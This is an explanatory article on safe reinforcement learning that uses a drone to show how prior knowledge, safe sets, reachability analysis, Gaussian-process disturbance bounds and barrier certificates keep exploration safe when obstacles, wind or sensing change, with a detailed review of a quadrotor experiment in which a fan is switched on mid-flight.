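# Prior knowledge in safe reinforcement learning: how a drone's safe region changes with its environment

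## What an agent must know before it can explore safely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a drone, say, its position and speed), chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its policy. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward it can expect over time, called the expected return. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where reasonable performance, or respect for safety constraints, matters during learning, during later use, or both.

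An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may settle on a mediocre habit, because it never finds out how the alternatives would have turned out. So it has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not know. The simplest method is ε-greedy selection, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. A drone that makes ten decisions a second with ε at 0.05 would act randomly every two seconds on average. That is harmless in a simulator. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that a standard agent of the time made around a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff, a figure from 2017 work by Saunders and colleagues. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world.

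Safe exploration means learning by trial without ever breaking the safety requirement, even on the first flight. The agent therefore needs some prior knowledge, or prior for short, before it takes off. This can be anything it has to work from at that point, such as a model of how the drone moves, a bound on how wrong that model can be, a cautious policy, recorded flights, or a rule.

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández noted that ε-greedy exploration could produce constant crashes in a standard test task, a helicopter learning to hover. They traced the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. It described the usual engineering solution as hard-coding the avoidance of known catastrophes. For example, a robot helicopter that comes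 too close to the ground stops following its learned policy and spins up its propellers to gain height. According to the paper, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time.

The same list included distributional shift, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that had found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors and then moved to an office. They worried less about the drop in performance than about the misplaced confidence that goes with it, since a learned check of whether a route is clear, for example, can fail silently on data unlike its training data. They treated exploration and shift in separate sections. A drone that learns over an open field, its source environment, and then has to fly in a wood, its target environment, faces both problems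 at once, because its first explorations were safe only thanks to what it knew about the field.

### Reward, cost and a budget

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, list the ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a safety threshold $d$, and a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, receives a reward and a cost, and moves on. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a version for episodes of a fixed length $T$, which needs no discount:

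$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f)\le d,\qquad\text{where}\quad J_g(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ is the dynamics, the function that turns a state and an action into the next state, apart from random noise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost does not exceed the budget $d$.

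If the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for every crash, a large enough reward can outweigh a crash, and the designer has to guess how much reward each crash should cancel. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason for keeping total reward separate from total penalties, so that the agent cannot trade harmful behaviour for a higher score.

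The constraint is weaker than it looks because it limits only the average cost. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and $d$ is 0.01. A policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred meets the constraint, yet a training run of a thousand such flights would include about ten crashes. Setting $d$ to zero rules out crashes, since costs are never negative here, but the agent then needs far better knowledge to show that even one policy meets the constraint. Some researchers don't use an average. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires the state to satisfy the constraint at every step, indefinitely.

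There is also the matter of when the constraint applies. As written, the formula describes the policy that comes out at the end. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained processes ensure safety only once they have converged, and may violate the constraint on the way there. Safe exploration asks for more. If $\pi_n$ is the policy the agent flies in episode $n$, then

$$J_c(\pi_n,f)\le d\quad\text{for every } n=0,1,2,\dots$$

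The drone may fly poorly while it learns, but it must not exceed the budget. Because the agent does not know the true dynamics $f$ in this line, it cannot compute the quantity it must keep within the budget.

### Acceptable states and safe states

It is often more natural to specify where a drone must not be than to limit its average cost. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) starts from such a specification and distinguishes two sets of states that are both ordinarily called "safe".

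The constraint set contains the states that are acceptable in themselves, such as all positions not inside a tree. One can describe it with a function that is zero or positive where the state is acceptable and negative where it is not, such as the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. The safe set is the smaller set of states from which some available control keeps the agent inside the constraint set from then on. A drone one metre from a trunk and closing at 10 m/s is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no available control can prevent the collision.

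The definition requires only that some control work, not that every control be harmless. That control must work against every disturbance the designer considers possible. A disturbance is the part of the real motion that the agent's model leaves out. For a drone, it comes mostly from wind, but also from a worn propeller or a simplification in the equations. Fisac and colleagues assume that the designer can bound the disturbance at each state. They define the safe set as the largest subset of the constraint set in which the controller can keep the system under any disturbance within that bound.

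This definition is friendlier to a learner than it may sound. A drone moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set only across the edge. In the interior the agent may therefore do anything it likes, random exploration included, provided that a safe action takes over at the edge. A component that checks a proposed action against a model or a rule and replaces it if it is unsafe is a safety filter, or shield. (Finding the edge is the expensive part; reachability analysis, which works out from which states a worst-case disturbance could force a failure, is one way to do it.)

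Yang, Zheng and Li refine the idea by working with pairs of a state and an action, since in the same state one action may be safe and another fatal. A pair belongs to their "feasible zone" only if its state is acceptable and, for every next state the agent's model allows, there is an action that forms another pair in the zone. They also forbid the agent from avoiding a crash by stopping the experiment just before it.

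### A drone in front of a tree

Take a drone that flies straight at a tree. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and the drone can only brake, not swerve (a drone that could swerve would have a larger safe set). It flies at speed $v$, needs a reaction time $t$ before it begins to slow, and then loses speed at a constant rate $a$. It covers $tv$ metres while it reacts and $v^2/2a$ metres while it brakes, so it stops in time only if its distance $x$ from the tree satisfies

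$$x \;\ge\; tv+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s², the drone needs 12 m to stop from 10 m/s (2 m of reaction, 10 m of braking) and 3.5 m from 5 m/s. A state here pairs the drone's distance from the tree with its speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the drone has not hit the tree, at any speed, while the safe set contains only those in which it also has enough room to stop. This limit did not exist before the tree was there, so a policy that learned to cruise at 10 m/s was safe in the open field.

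A new obstacle such as the tree changes the constraint set, because some positions that were acceptable no longer are. The safe set changes with it by much more than the thickness of the trunk, because at 10 m/s the 12 m in front of the tree is also unsafe.

If the tree stays where it is but a wind cuts the drone's braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs 14.5 m at 10 m/s instead of 12 m. The constraint set is unchanged, but the new dynamics shrink the safe set. A drone 13 m from the tree at 10 m/s was safe in calm air, but in the wind it can't avoid violating the constraint, and a map would not show the difference.

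Worse sensing leaves both sets unchanged, but the drone can no longer tell where it is relative to them. Suppose the air is calm, but in poor light the drone's sensors reach only 8 m. With nothing in view, the next tree may be 8.1 m away, or there may be no tree at all. To be safe in either case, the drone has to fly as if a tree stood just beyond its view, which limits it to 8 m/s (1.6 m of reaction plus 6.4 m of braking makes 8 m). At its old 10 m/s, it would see the tree at 8 m, start to brake at 6 m, and hit the trunk at about 6.3 m/s.

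The changes compound, as the same formula shows (distances rounded up, speeds rounded down):

| Braking | Distance needed at 5 m/s | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Top speed with 8 m of sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s² (calm) | 3.5 m | 12 m | 8 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (wind) | 4.2 m | 14.5 m | 7.2 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (stronger wind) | 5.2 m | 18.7 m | 6.3 m/s |

Treating obstacles, dynamics and sensing separately is useful because gaps in each require different knowledge to fix. For example, a drone with a better map still has to account for the wind, and even a perfect model of its brakes won't help it avoid a tree it cannot see.

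The table can also show the effect of a wrong bound. Suppose the designer allowed for wind, but only down to braking of 4 m/s², and built a shield that applies full braking 14.5 m from the tree. If the real braking is 3 m/s², the drone hits the tree at 5 m/s even though the shield works as designed. The designer could have assumed 3 m/s² from the start, but the drone would then have had to stay 18.7 m away even on calm days. Fisac and colleagues describe this dilemma in general terms. A tighter bound on the disturbance gives a larger safe set and so more freedom to learn, but a bound that fails to contain the real disturbance can let the system take an action that breaks the constraint.

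### Why the agent cannot start from nothing

Could a clever enough learner do without a prior? No, and the argument is short.

Two environments can agree on everything the agent has seen so far and differ only in the next state, which is harmless in one and fatal in the other. Because the agent's experience is the same in both, it must enter that state with the same probability in both, so choosing at random does not help. If it enters, it dies in the second environment, and if it stays out, it is safe in both but never learns that the state was harmless in the first. No learner can explore that state and be safe in both environments. García and Fernández make the same point about random exploration, which has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable.

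An agent needs prior knowledge even to stay out of unsafe states. A drone on the ground can stay safe by doing nothing, but a drone in the air that does nothing will fall. It must be told beforehand that hovering is safe and how to hover. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed" because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the dynamics.

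In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) turn the two-worlds argument into a theorem about how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. They start with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions has an unboundedly good outcome and the other an unboundedly bad one, so the agent can only guess. In their easier version, the agent has two options in each of $T$ rounds. It can abstain, which always brings 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier, which brings at most 1 and may bring an arbitrarily large loss. The agent knows that abstaining is safe, that committing earns a positive reward in the situation the policy was trained for, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations.

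Suppose every situation the agent meets lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Two worlds fit these facts. Committing earns 1 per round in the good world and $1-LT$ in the bad one, and abstaining doesn't reveal which world the agent is in. With $L=1$ and $T=100$ rounds, a single trial in the bad world loses 99, while abstaining every round in the good world forgoes 100. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret (its total shortfall compared with the best choices in hindsight) that grows more slowly than $T$. Their agent had a safe default, a smoothness bound and a good starting policy, but these told it too little about situations so far from the familiar one. A drone trained over a field and released in a dense wood seems to be in the same position.

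A bleaker result is older. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent with a guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in *any* environment that a computer could simulate. They assume that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. Then for any event one cares to name, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent at some point loses the ability to bring it about. Let the event be the agent's own destruction, and the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The reason is that an agent which must be sure of finding the best policy everywhere has to keep trying everything, over and over. (The guarantee itself has a grim loophole. It compares the agent with the best that is possible from wherever the agent then is, so a wreck counts as optimal, there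 being nothing better for a wreck to do.)

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other and so can recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for a drone, which cannot fly again after it crashes. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity may have misled the field about the environments where exploration is dangerous.

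Their theorem covers agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, but a drone's designer can exclude nearly all of them. Fisac and colleagues remark that a robot's designer always has some knowledge of how it moves. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument for priors than against learning. Cohen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and give their own agent a mentor who does the exploring. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also argues that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments, so it needs outside guidance. The mentor only has to know one safe action and does not have to recognise every catastrophe.

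Yang, Zheng and Li note that an agent with a high-fidelity simulator or a massive set of recorded data can learn without risk and doesn't need safe exploration. But the simulator is itself a very large prior, and they add that perfect simulators are rare for real robots. Wherever the simulator is wrong, the agent still faces unknown states.

The prior doesn't have to be big. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge of tigers to answer. But the prior must be able to grow. Yang, Zheng and Li study an agent that begins with an uncertain model, which lists all the next states it considers possible for each state and action. Long lists make the feasible zone small, because every possibility on a list has to be acceptable. Inside the zone, the agent can try everything and replace each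 list with the one true outcome. They prove that the zone can grow only if the agent also rules out possibilities *outside* it, where it can't collect data. To do this using data from inside the zone, the agent must assume continuity, for instance that the outcomes of two similar actions in similar states differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between those states and actions.

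The drone can learn something about braking at 5.5 m/s from tests at 5 m/s, provided that someone has vouched that braking does not change abruptly with speed. It can then test 5.5 m/s and continue to higher speeds in the same way. The process stops when neither the model nor the zone can improve, and the zone may well still be smaller than the true safe set. Continuity is a reasonable assumption for brakes, and often for wind, but it does not help with trees. A kilometre of clear air does not show how near the next tree is, so the drone needs a map or a sensor.

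### What a prior can consist of

Vignola and colleagues state two conditions that pull against each other, and any prior that is to support a guarantee has to meet something like both. The set of models that the agent considers possible must be wide enough to contain the true dynamics. It must also be narrow enough that at least one policy is safe under every model in the set, with a margin $\Delta$ to spare:

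$$J_c(\pi,f)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for all } f \text{ in the set.}$$

In the tree example, if the drone assumes only that its braking is somewhere between 0 and 10 m/s², the assumption is surely true, but the drone can certify only standing still as safe. If it assumes that braking is exactly 5 m/s², it can certify flight at 10 m/s from 12 m from the tree, but the assumption becomes false as soon as the wind rises.

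A model with an error bound is the most explicit way to meet both conditions. The designer specifies a nominal model and a limit on how far reality may depart from it. Together, these define an uncertainty set, which contains every model (or environment) the designer considers possible. Wendl and colleagues describe a version in which a simulator provides the nominal model and the limit is the largest error between simulated and real motion, called the sim-to-real gap. The simulator may be crude, as long as the actual error never exceeds the limit.

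An agent can get its prior knowledge from recorded data instead of equations. In the helicopter work of Abbeel and colleagues, as García and Fernández recount it, a teacher flies the task and the program learns a model of the dynamics from the recorded flights. It then works out a policy on that model offline before trying it on the real machine. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 competition used an evolutionary method. The starting population included neural networks copied from error-free teachers, and the method allowed only slight changes to them. García and Fernández doubt that a good start is enough, because later exploration can lead to states that no demonstration covers, where the agent has no information on how to act. They also note that an agent using experience from a related task must first acquire that experience, which it cannot always do safely, and that transferring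 it is not always trivial. Both points apply directly to a change of environment.

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a policy. A slow, cautious way of flying that never hits anything is useful even if nobody can say exactly why it is safe. Learning can start from this policy, or the policy can serve as a fallback that takes over when the learning policy might cause harm. Yang, Simão and colleagues say that work relying on a safe initial policy has largely neglected where that policy comes from. They train theirs in a controlled source task, where accidents do not matter.

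Rules are the easiest form of prior knowledge to supply. For example, a rule can make a helicopter climb when it gets too low. Amodei and colleagues describe a less restrictive rule, which lets a quadcopter try any action when it is far enough from the ground, because a person or another policy will have time to rescue it. This is safe only if the quadcopter's altitude is known and a rescue is possible from that height.

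Finally, the agent may have a teacher. In the schemes that García and Fernández survey, the agent asks for advice when its confidence in a state is low, or the teacher steps in unprompted. This kind of prior requires the least to be built into the agent, but it is probably the hardest to maintain. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may need to explore too often, or too fast, for a person to judge each action, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system will have a supervisor.

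Whether these priors remain valid depends on which part of the environment changes. A rule to stay 20 m above the ground can still work in fairly strong wind, but it fails over trees 25 m high. Flights recorded in calm air remain accurate for calm air, but may not show how the drone behaves in wind. A braking model with a valid error bound doesn't depend on where the trees are. A fallback policy of stopping and hovering depends on the brakes, the wind, and detecting the obstacle in time.

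### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function together with its uncertainty at every point, and it is a common way to write down a prior about motion so that data can refine it. The designer supplies a mean function $\mu$, which is the best guess before any measurement, and a kernel $k(z,z')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two points $z$ and $z'$ go together; usually nearby points go together closely and distant ones hardly at all. After measurements $y$ at points $Z$, with noise of variance $\sigma_w^2$, the prediction at a new point $z$ has the mean and variance

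$$\mu_n(z)=\mu(z)+\mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\big(y-\mu(Z)\big),\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(z)$ collects the kernel values between $z$ and the measured points, $\mathbf{K}$ those among the measured points, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first formula starts from the prior guess and shifts it towards what the measurements showed, more strongly near them. The second starts from the prior uncertainty and subtracts what the measurements have settled. An invented example: the drone's model may be wrong about its braking by an unknown amount that varies along its route, with a prior guess of 0, a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and a kernel of the common bell-shaped kind with a length scale of 10 m. One nearly noise-free measurement finds an error of −1 m/s². At that spot the uncertainty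 falls almost to zero. Ten metres further on, the prediction is −0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and thirty metres further on it is back to about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, as if the drone had measured nothing.

The interval around the prediction is useful for safe exploration because it can carry a guarantee. Under the assumptions of Vignola and colleagues, the true function lies within $\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ of $\mu_n(z)$ at every point and after every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A shield can then treat the interval as the disturbance bound and plan for the worst value in it. The multiplier $\beta_n$ is the sum of a term that grows with how much the agent could have learned from the data and a constant $B$, which limits how far the true function may depart from the prior guess, measured on a scale that the kernel defines. The designer has to know or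 assume a value for $B$, because the agent does not learn it from its flights.

The measured values $y$ do not appear in the variance formula. With the kernel held fixed, the model's confidence at a point depends only on where the drone has measured, not on what it found there. This matters when the environment changes. If the drone maps a stretch of calm air thoroughly and a wind then springs up, the model goes on predicting calm with a narrow interval, and the first surprising measurements move the prediction without widening the interval. Fisac and colleagues refit the kernel's settings whenever a new batch of data comes in, so in their system the measured values do affect the variance indirectly. Between batches, a separate check compares new observations with the model's predictions, and the safe controller steps in early if trust in the computed guarantees falls too low.

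## A quadrotor learning to fly when a fan is switched on

Fisac and colleagues tested their definition of the safe set, given above, on real quadrotors, which are small helicopters with four rotors. The drones learned by trial and error to move up and down in a room. During one flight, the researchers switched on a fan that the drone's model did not include.

The learning task was small. An on-board controller kept the drone level and in place sideways, and a motion capture system measured its position and speed from outside. The learner only set the vertical thrust. The state therefore has two parts, the altitude $x_1$ and the vertical velocity $x_2$, which change as

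$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=k_T\,u+g+k_0+d(x).$$

Here $u$ is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and $g$ is gravity at −9.8 m/s². The researchers found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by putting the drone on a scale and reading how much lighter it became at different thrust commands. The last term, $d(x)$, is the disturbance, which the drone can measure in flight by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration. The constraint set contains all altitudes from the floor at 0 m to the ceiling at 2.8 m.

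So the prior consisted of two constants from a scale, the height of the room, and a bound on how large $d(x)$ could be.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by treating the flight as a game. One player chooses the thrust and wants to keep the drone off the floor and the ceiling. An opponent chooses the disturbance, within the bound, and wants to drive the drone into one of them. The score is the smallest distance from floor or ceiling that the drone ever reaches, and it is negative if the drone goes through. If $l(x)$ is that distance in state $x$, the value of the game is

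$$V(x)=\inf_{\beta}\;\sup_{u(\cdot)}\;\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l\big(x(t)\big),$$

where $u(\cdot)$ is the whole course of thrust commands and $\beta$ is the opponent's strategy, which can react to each command at once but cannot foresee later ones. The safe set contains the states where $V(x)\ge 0$. Real wind has no strategy, but a controller that can hold out against the best opponent can also hold out against any other disturbance within the bound.

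A computer calculates $V$ on a grid of altitudes and velocities. It starts with $V=l$, as if the game ended immediately, and steps backwards in time, lowering the value wherever the opponent can force the drone into a worse position. The rule for each step is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name. Once $V$ stops changing, the computer also has a safe action for every state, which is the thrust that keeps $V$ as high as possible against the worst disturbance. The drone's software only has to look up $V$ and the safe action in a table.

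Near the floor, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full thrust in still air accelerates the drone upwards at 4 m/s². If the disturbance is bounded by ±1.5 m/s², only 2.5 m/s² is guaranteed, so a drone falling at 2 m/s needs up to 0.8 m to stop. This is the braking distance from the tree example, measured downwards.

A wider bound shrinks the safe set quickly. At ±3.5 m/s², the same drone falling at 2 m/s would need 4 m to stop, which is more than the room has, so falling that fast would be unsafe at any altitude. Beyond ±4 m/s², the safe set is empty because the opponent can push even a hovering drone to the floor. A narrow bound of ±0.5 m/s² reduces the stopping distance to 0.57 m and gives the learner more freedom to experiment. But if the true disturbance is 1.5 m/s² downward, the guarantee no longer holds and the drone hits the floor at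 about 1.1 m/s, much as it hit the tree when the designer underestimated the wind.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can keep the drone inside the set of states where $V$ is at least some chosen positive value, provided that the bound is correct along the set's edge. For example, from the states where $V$ is at least 0.3 m, the drone can always keep 30 cm away from floor and ceiling. The bound can be wrong closer to the floor, because the drone never goes there. A bound that has become wrong near the floor therefore does not invalidate the whole analysis, as long as the drone retreats before it crosses the last contour on which the bound still holds.

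### Checking the bound in flight

To retreat in time, the drone must detect that the bound has failed. Computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes, and sometimes has to happen on the ground, so Fisac and colleagues added a faster check that runs between updates.

The researchers model the disturbance as a Gaussian process and take the 95% interval at each state as the bound. As new measurements come in, the drone recalculates $\lambda(x)$, the probability that the disturbance at its current state lies within the bound used for $V$. Right after $V$ is updated, $\lambda$ is 0.95 everywhere. Suppose the interval at some altitude runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1, and new readings then shift the predicted disturbance there from 0 to 1.5. If the standard deviation stays the same, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.68. In the flights, the researchers held the standard deviation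 at its old value to keep the program simple. The interval stays as narrow as before, which is the weakness of Gaussian processes described earlier, but the drop in $\lambda$ shows that the prediction has moved towards the edge of the old bound.

The switching rule combines the two quantities. With a threshold $\lambda_0$ that the designer picks,

$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}\text{the learner's choice} & \text{if } V(x)>0 \text{ and } \lambda(x)>\lambda_0,\\ \text{the safe action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

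A threshold close to 0.95 makes the safe controller take over after small deviations, while a low threshold lets the drone fly longer with a bound that may already be wrong. The learner gets control back once both conditions hold again.

This rule guarantees only that, at the drone's current state, the safe action keeps $V$ from falling with probability at least $\lambda(x)$. The guarantee doesn't cover the next metre of flight. Fisac and colleagues also worked out a global version, which tracks the probability that the bound holds along at least one complete contour of $V$ between the drone and the edge of the safe set. But the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at a time, and even an approximation was demanding to compute in real time during flight. All their flights used either the local rule or no check.

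### Three flights

The researchers first showed that the safe controller could protect a drone that had not yet learned to fly. They released a Pelican, the heavier of their two models, in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller set to zero. The bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and the confidence check and safe-set updates were both off. The task was to switch between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The drone fell at once. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the safe controller commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover a little above the floor.

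For about the next half minute, the two controllers alternated near the edge. The learner made little progress because a policy is evaluated from what happens when the drone follows it, and the drone was mostly following the safe controller. At about 40 s the learner managed to climb, which gave it longer stretches of its own flying to learn from. By 60 s the drone roughly followed its target, and the safe controller stepped in only on the steep descents.

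In another flight the Pelican began with hand-tuned weights and the same ±1.5 m/s² bound, but this time it replaced the bound with one learned from flight data. After 10 s it fitted a Gaussian process to its data and spent about 2 s computing a new safe set. This set was too large because the model had too few data points and underestimated its uncertainty. Soon afterwards the drone measured disturbances close to the limits of the new bound, $\lambda$ fell, and the safe controller repeatedly stopped it from descending. A third safe set, based on 20 s of data, was between the first two in size, and the interruptions stopped. The drone later flew outside its original safe set, which the learned bound allowed. Throughout the flight it stayed inside the set that the computation finally settled on, even before it had computed that set.

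This seems to be a good test of the check's value, because the error came from the learning itself. A designer who updates a bound from data will sometimes narrow it too far, and more data can correct the mistake only if the drone doesn't crash before collecting it.

For the fan flight, Fisac and colleagues used the Hummingbird, a lighter drone that wind affects more. They set the bound at ±2 m/s², well above the model's error in still air, and turned off updates to the safe set. The drone followed a slow wave up and down. At about 45 s they switched on a fan on the floor, which pointed at the drone from the side and slightly upwards, so it affected the drone more the lower it flew. The fan disturbed the vertical motion mostly indirectly, by making the on-board controller work harder to keep the drone level and in place, an effect the model had no term for.

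Without the confidence check, the drone followed its target down into the airflow and hit the ground several times. The safe controller was still available, but it relied on a bound that no longer held. With the check on, the drone detected the mismatch near the floor, switched to the safe controller, and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight, even when the target descended into it again.

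Only the inner part of the old safe set carried over to the new conditions. The drone did not learn to fly in the fan's wind, and with the updating off, it could not regain the lower part of the room.

### Conditions that made the retreat work

It helped that the fan blew hardest near the floor. The safe action from the old analysis pushes the drone towards higher $V$, which for a slow drone means away from both floor and ceiling, so near the floor it also pushed the drone out of the wind. If the wind had been strongest halfway up, the same rule would probably have driven the drone into it.

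The wind also grew gradually as the drone descended, so the drone could detect the change while an escape was still possible. The theory relies on gradual change like this, because it treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state that never jumps between neighbouring states. Switching on a fan means the function is no longer fixed, since the same altitude has one disturbance at 44 s and another at 46 s. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process so that old measurements count for less, but they propose this for conditions that change slowly.

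The evidence is thin, since it consists of single demonstrations. The fan comparison shows one trajectory with the check and one without. The analysis covers two dimensions, and according to the paper, both reachability and Gaussian processes scale badly as dimensions are added. A drone outdoors would also have to fly without the motion capture system.

For a drone moving from a field to a wood, the method's most serious limit is its assumption that the constraint set is fixed. The confidence check compares predicted with measured acceleration, and a tree does not affect the drone's acceleration until the drone hits it. If a tree appeared in the flight path, $\lambda$ would stay high and $V$ would still describe the empty room. The drone would need a sensor to detect the tree and then a new safe set that accounted for it, which is a problem for drones that sense obstacles in flight.

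### Updating the safe set instead of retreating

In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) recreated the fan experiment in simulation. After the wind began, the drone updated its safe set to determine how much of the space it could safely use again after retreating.

The main obstacle is computing time, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 50 grid points per dimension, the two-dimensional model needs 2,500 points, while a fuller ten-dimensional model, with position, velocity and tilt in all directions, needs almost $10^{17}$. Herbert and colleagues combined three shortcuts. First, they split the ten-dimensional model into two parts with four dimensions and one with two, which do not affect each other as long as the drone stays close to level. Second, they started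 each update from the previous $V$ instead of from the constraint set, a technique called warm-starting. Third, they solved the problem on a coarse grid before refining it. Earlier proofs show that a warm-started computation ends with either the exact safe set or a smaller one, so a poor starting point may restrict the drone more than necessary but does not make it less safe.

| Update | From scratch | With the shortcuts |
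| --- | --- | --- |
| Two dimensions, no change in the wind (average) | 2.60 s | 0.13 s |
| Two dimensions, after the wind starts | 2.43 s | 0.71 s |
| Ten dimensions, split into parts | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |

The computation is twenty times faster when nothing has changed but only about three times faster when the wind starts, presumably because the old solution is then further from the new one. Herbert and colleagues note that collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took up most of the wait after the wind started, so the drone returned to normal flight only slightly sooner than with the old method.

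In the simulation, the drone had trained for about 15 minutes under a bound of ±0.3 m/s². The wind then pushed it upwards with an average acceleration of 3.0 m/s², ten times the bound, at the lowest allowed altitude of 0.35 m, and more weakly higher up. The drone measured values outside its bound and withdrew to a smaller contour of the old $V$, much like the real Hummingbird. After the update, however, it could use the low altitudes again, because the new model included the wind's direction as well as its strength, and an upward wind makes flying near the floor less dangerous.

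This is a better result than permanent retreat, but the simulated wind was easier to handle than the real fan. It pushed the drone straight up, whereas the laboratory fan disturbed the drone's sideways control. The new safe set also depends on the wind continuing. If the fan stopped, a drone flying low would suddenly lose the support on which its safe set was based, and it would again need the confidence check to escape in time. The check also produced false alarms during training, when noise in the measurements sometimes made the safe set contract although the wind had not changed.

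In the ten-dimensional simulation, an update took 206.6 s on average while the rest of the software was running. Meanwhile, the drone had to stay inside the part of its old safe set that could still be trusted. This delay may be acceptable in a room with still air, but outdoor wind can change several times in three minutes.

Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, avoid the grid by assuming that they know which part of the model is wrong. In their quadrotor simulation, it is the mass. They train a safety policy beforehand that takes both the state and the mass as inputs. In flight, the drone keeps a range of plausible masses and simulates the safety policy for each one, starting from its current state. If it gets too close to the obstacle in any of these simulations, the safety policy takes over; otherwise the drone may do anything. As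 the drone moves, it learns more about its mass and narrows the range.

An update took 0.10 s for an eight-dimensional quadrotor model. In the hardest test, the drone started 5 to 10 cm above a cube and a controller pushed it downwards whenever this was safe according to the method. The drone avoided the cube in 95% of 200 trials, compared with 85% for a drone with a fixed safe set based on the wrong mass. From random starts, the fixed set did marginally better (99.5% compared with 98.5%), since the drone rarely came close to danger.

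Shih and colleagues also simulated a car that kept its first, cautious estimate of its own speed. It avoided the obstacle but swerved so early that it missed its goal, which a version that learned its speed did reach. The method is proven safe only if the list of candidate values is finite and includes the true one. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is lost for a continuous range, which the program can only sample. The method would also help little against a fan, because no value of the mass reproduces a wind that varies with altitude.

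### Barrier certificates

One can also skip the game and write down a candidate safe region directly. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and then requires every action to satisfy

$$\dot h(x)\ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

The drone may approach the edge, but more and more slowly. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, $h$ may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and by at most 0.01 per second when it is 0.01, so it never reaches zero. If every state in the region has an available action that meets this condition, $h$ is a barrier certificate. The safety filter picks whichever action meeting the condition is closest to the learner's choice, so it corrects the learner gently near the edge instead of taking over.

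*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt, 2017) combines this with a Gaussian process. The inequality has to hold for the worst disturbance in the model's confidence interval, so the region starts small and grows as the interval narrows. To speed this up, the drone repeatedly flies to whichever state in the region has the most uncertain prediction, takes a measurement there, and enlarges the region if it can. It stops when the region no longer grows.

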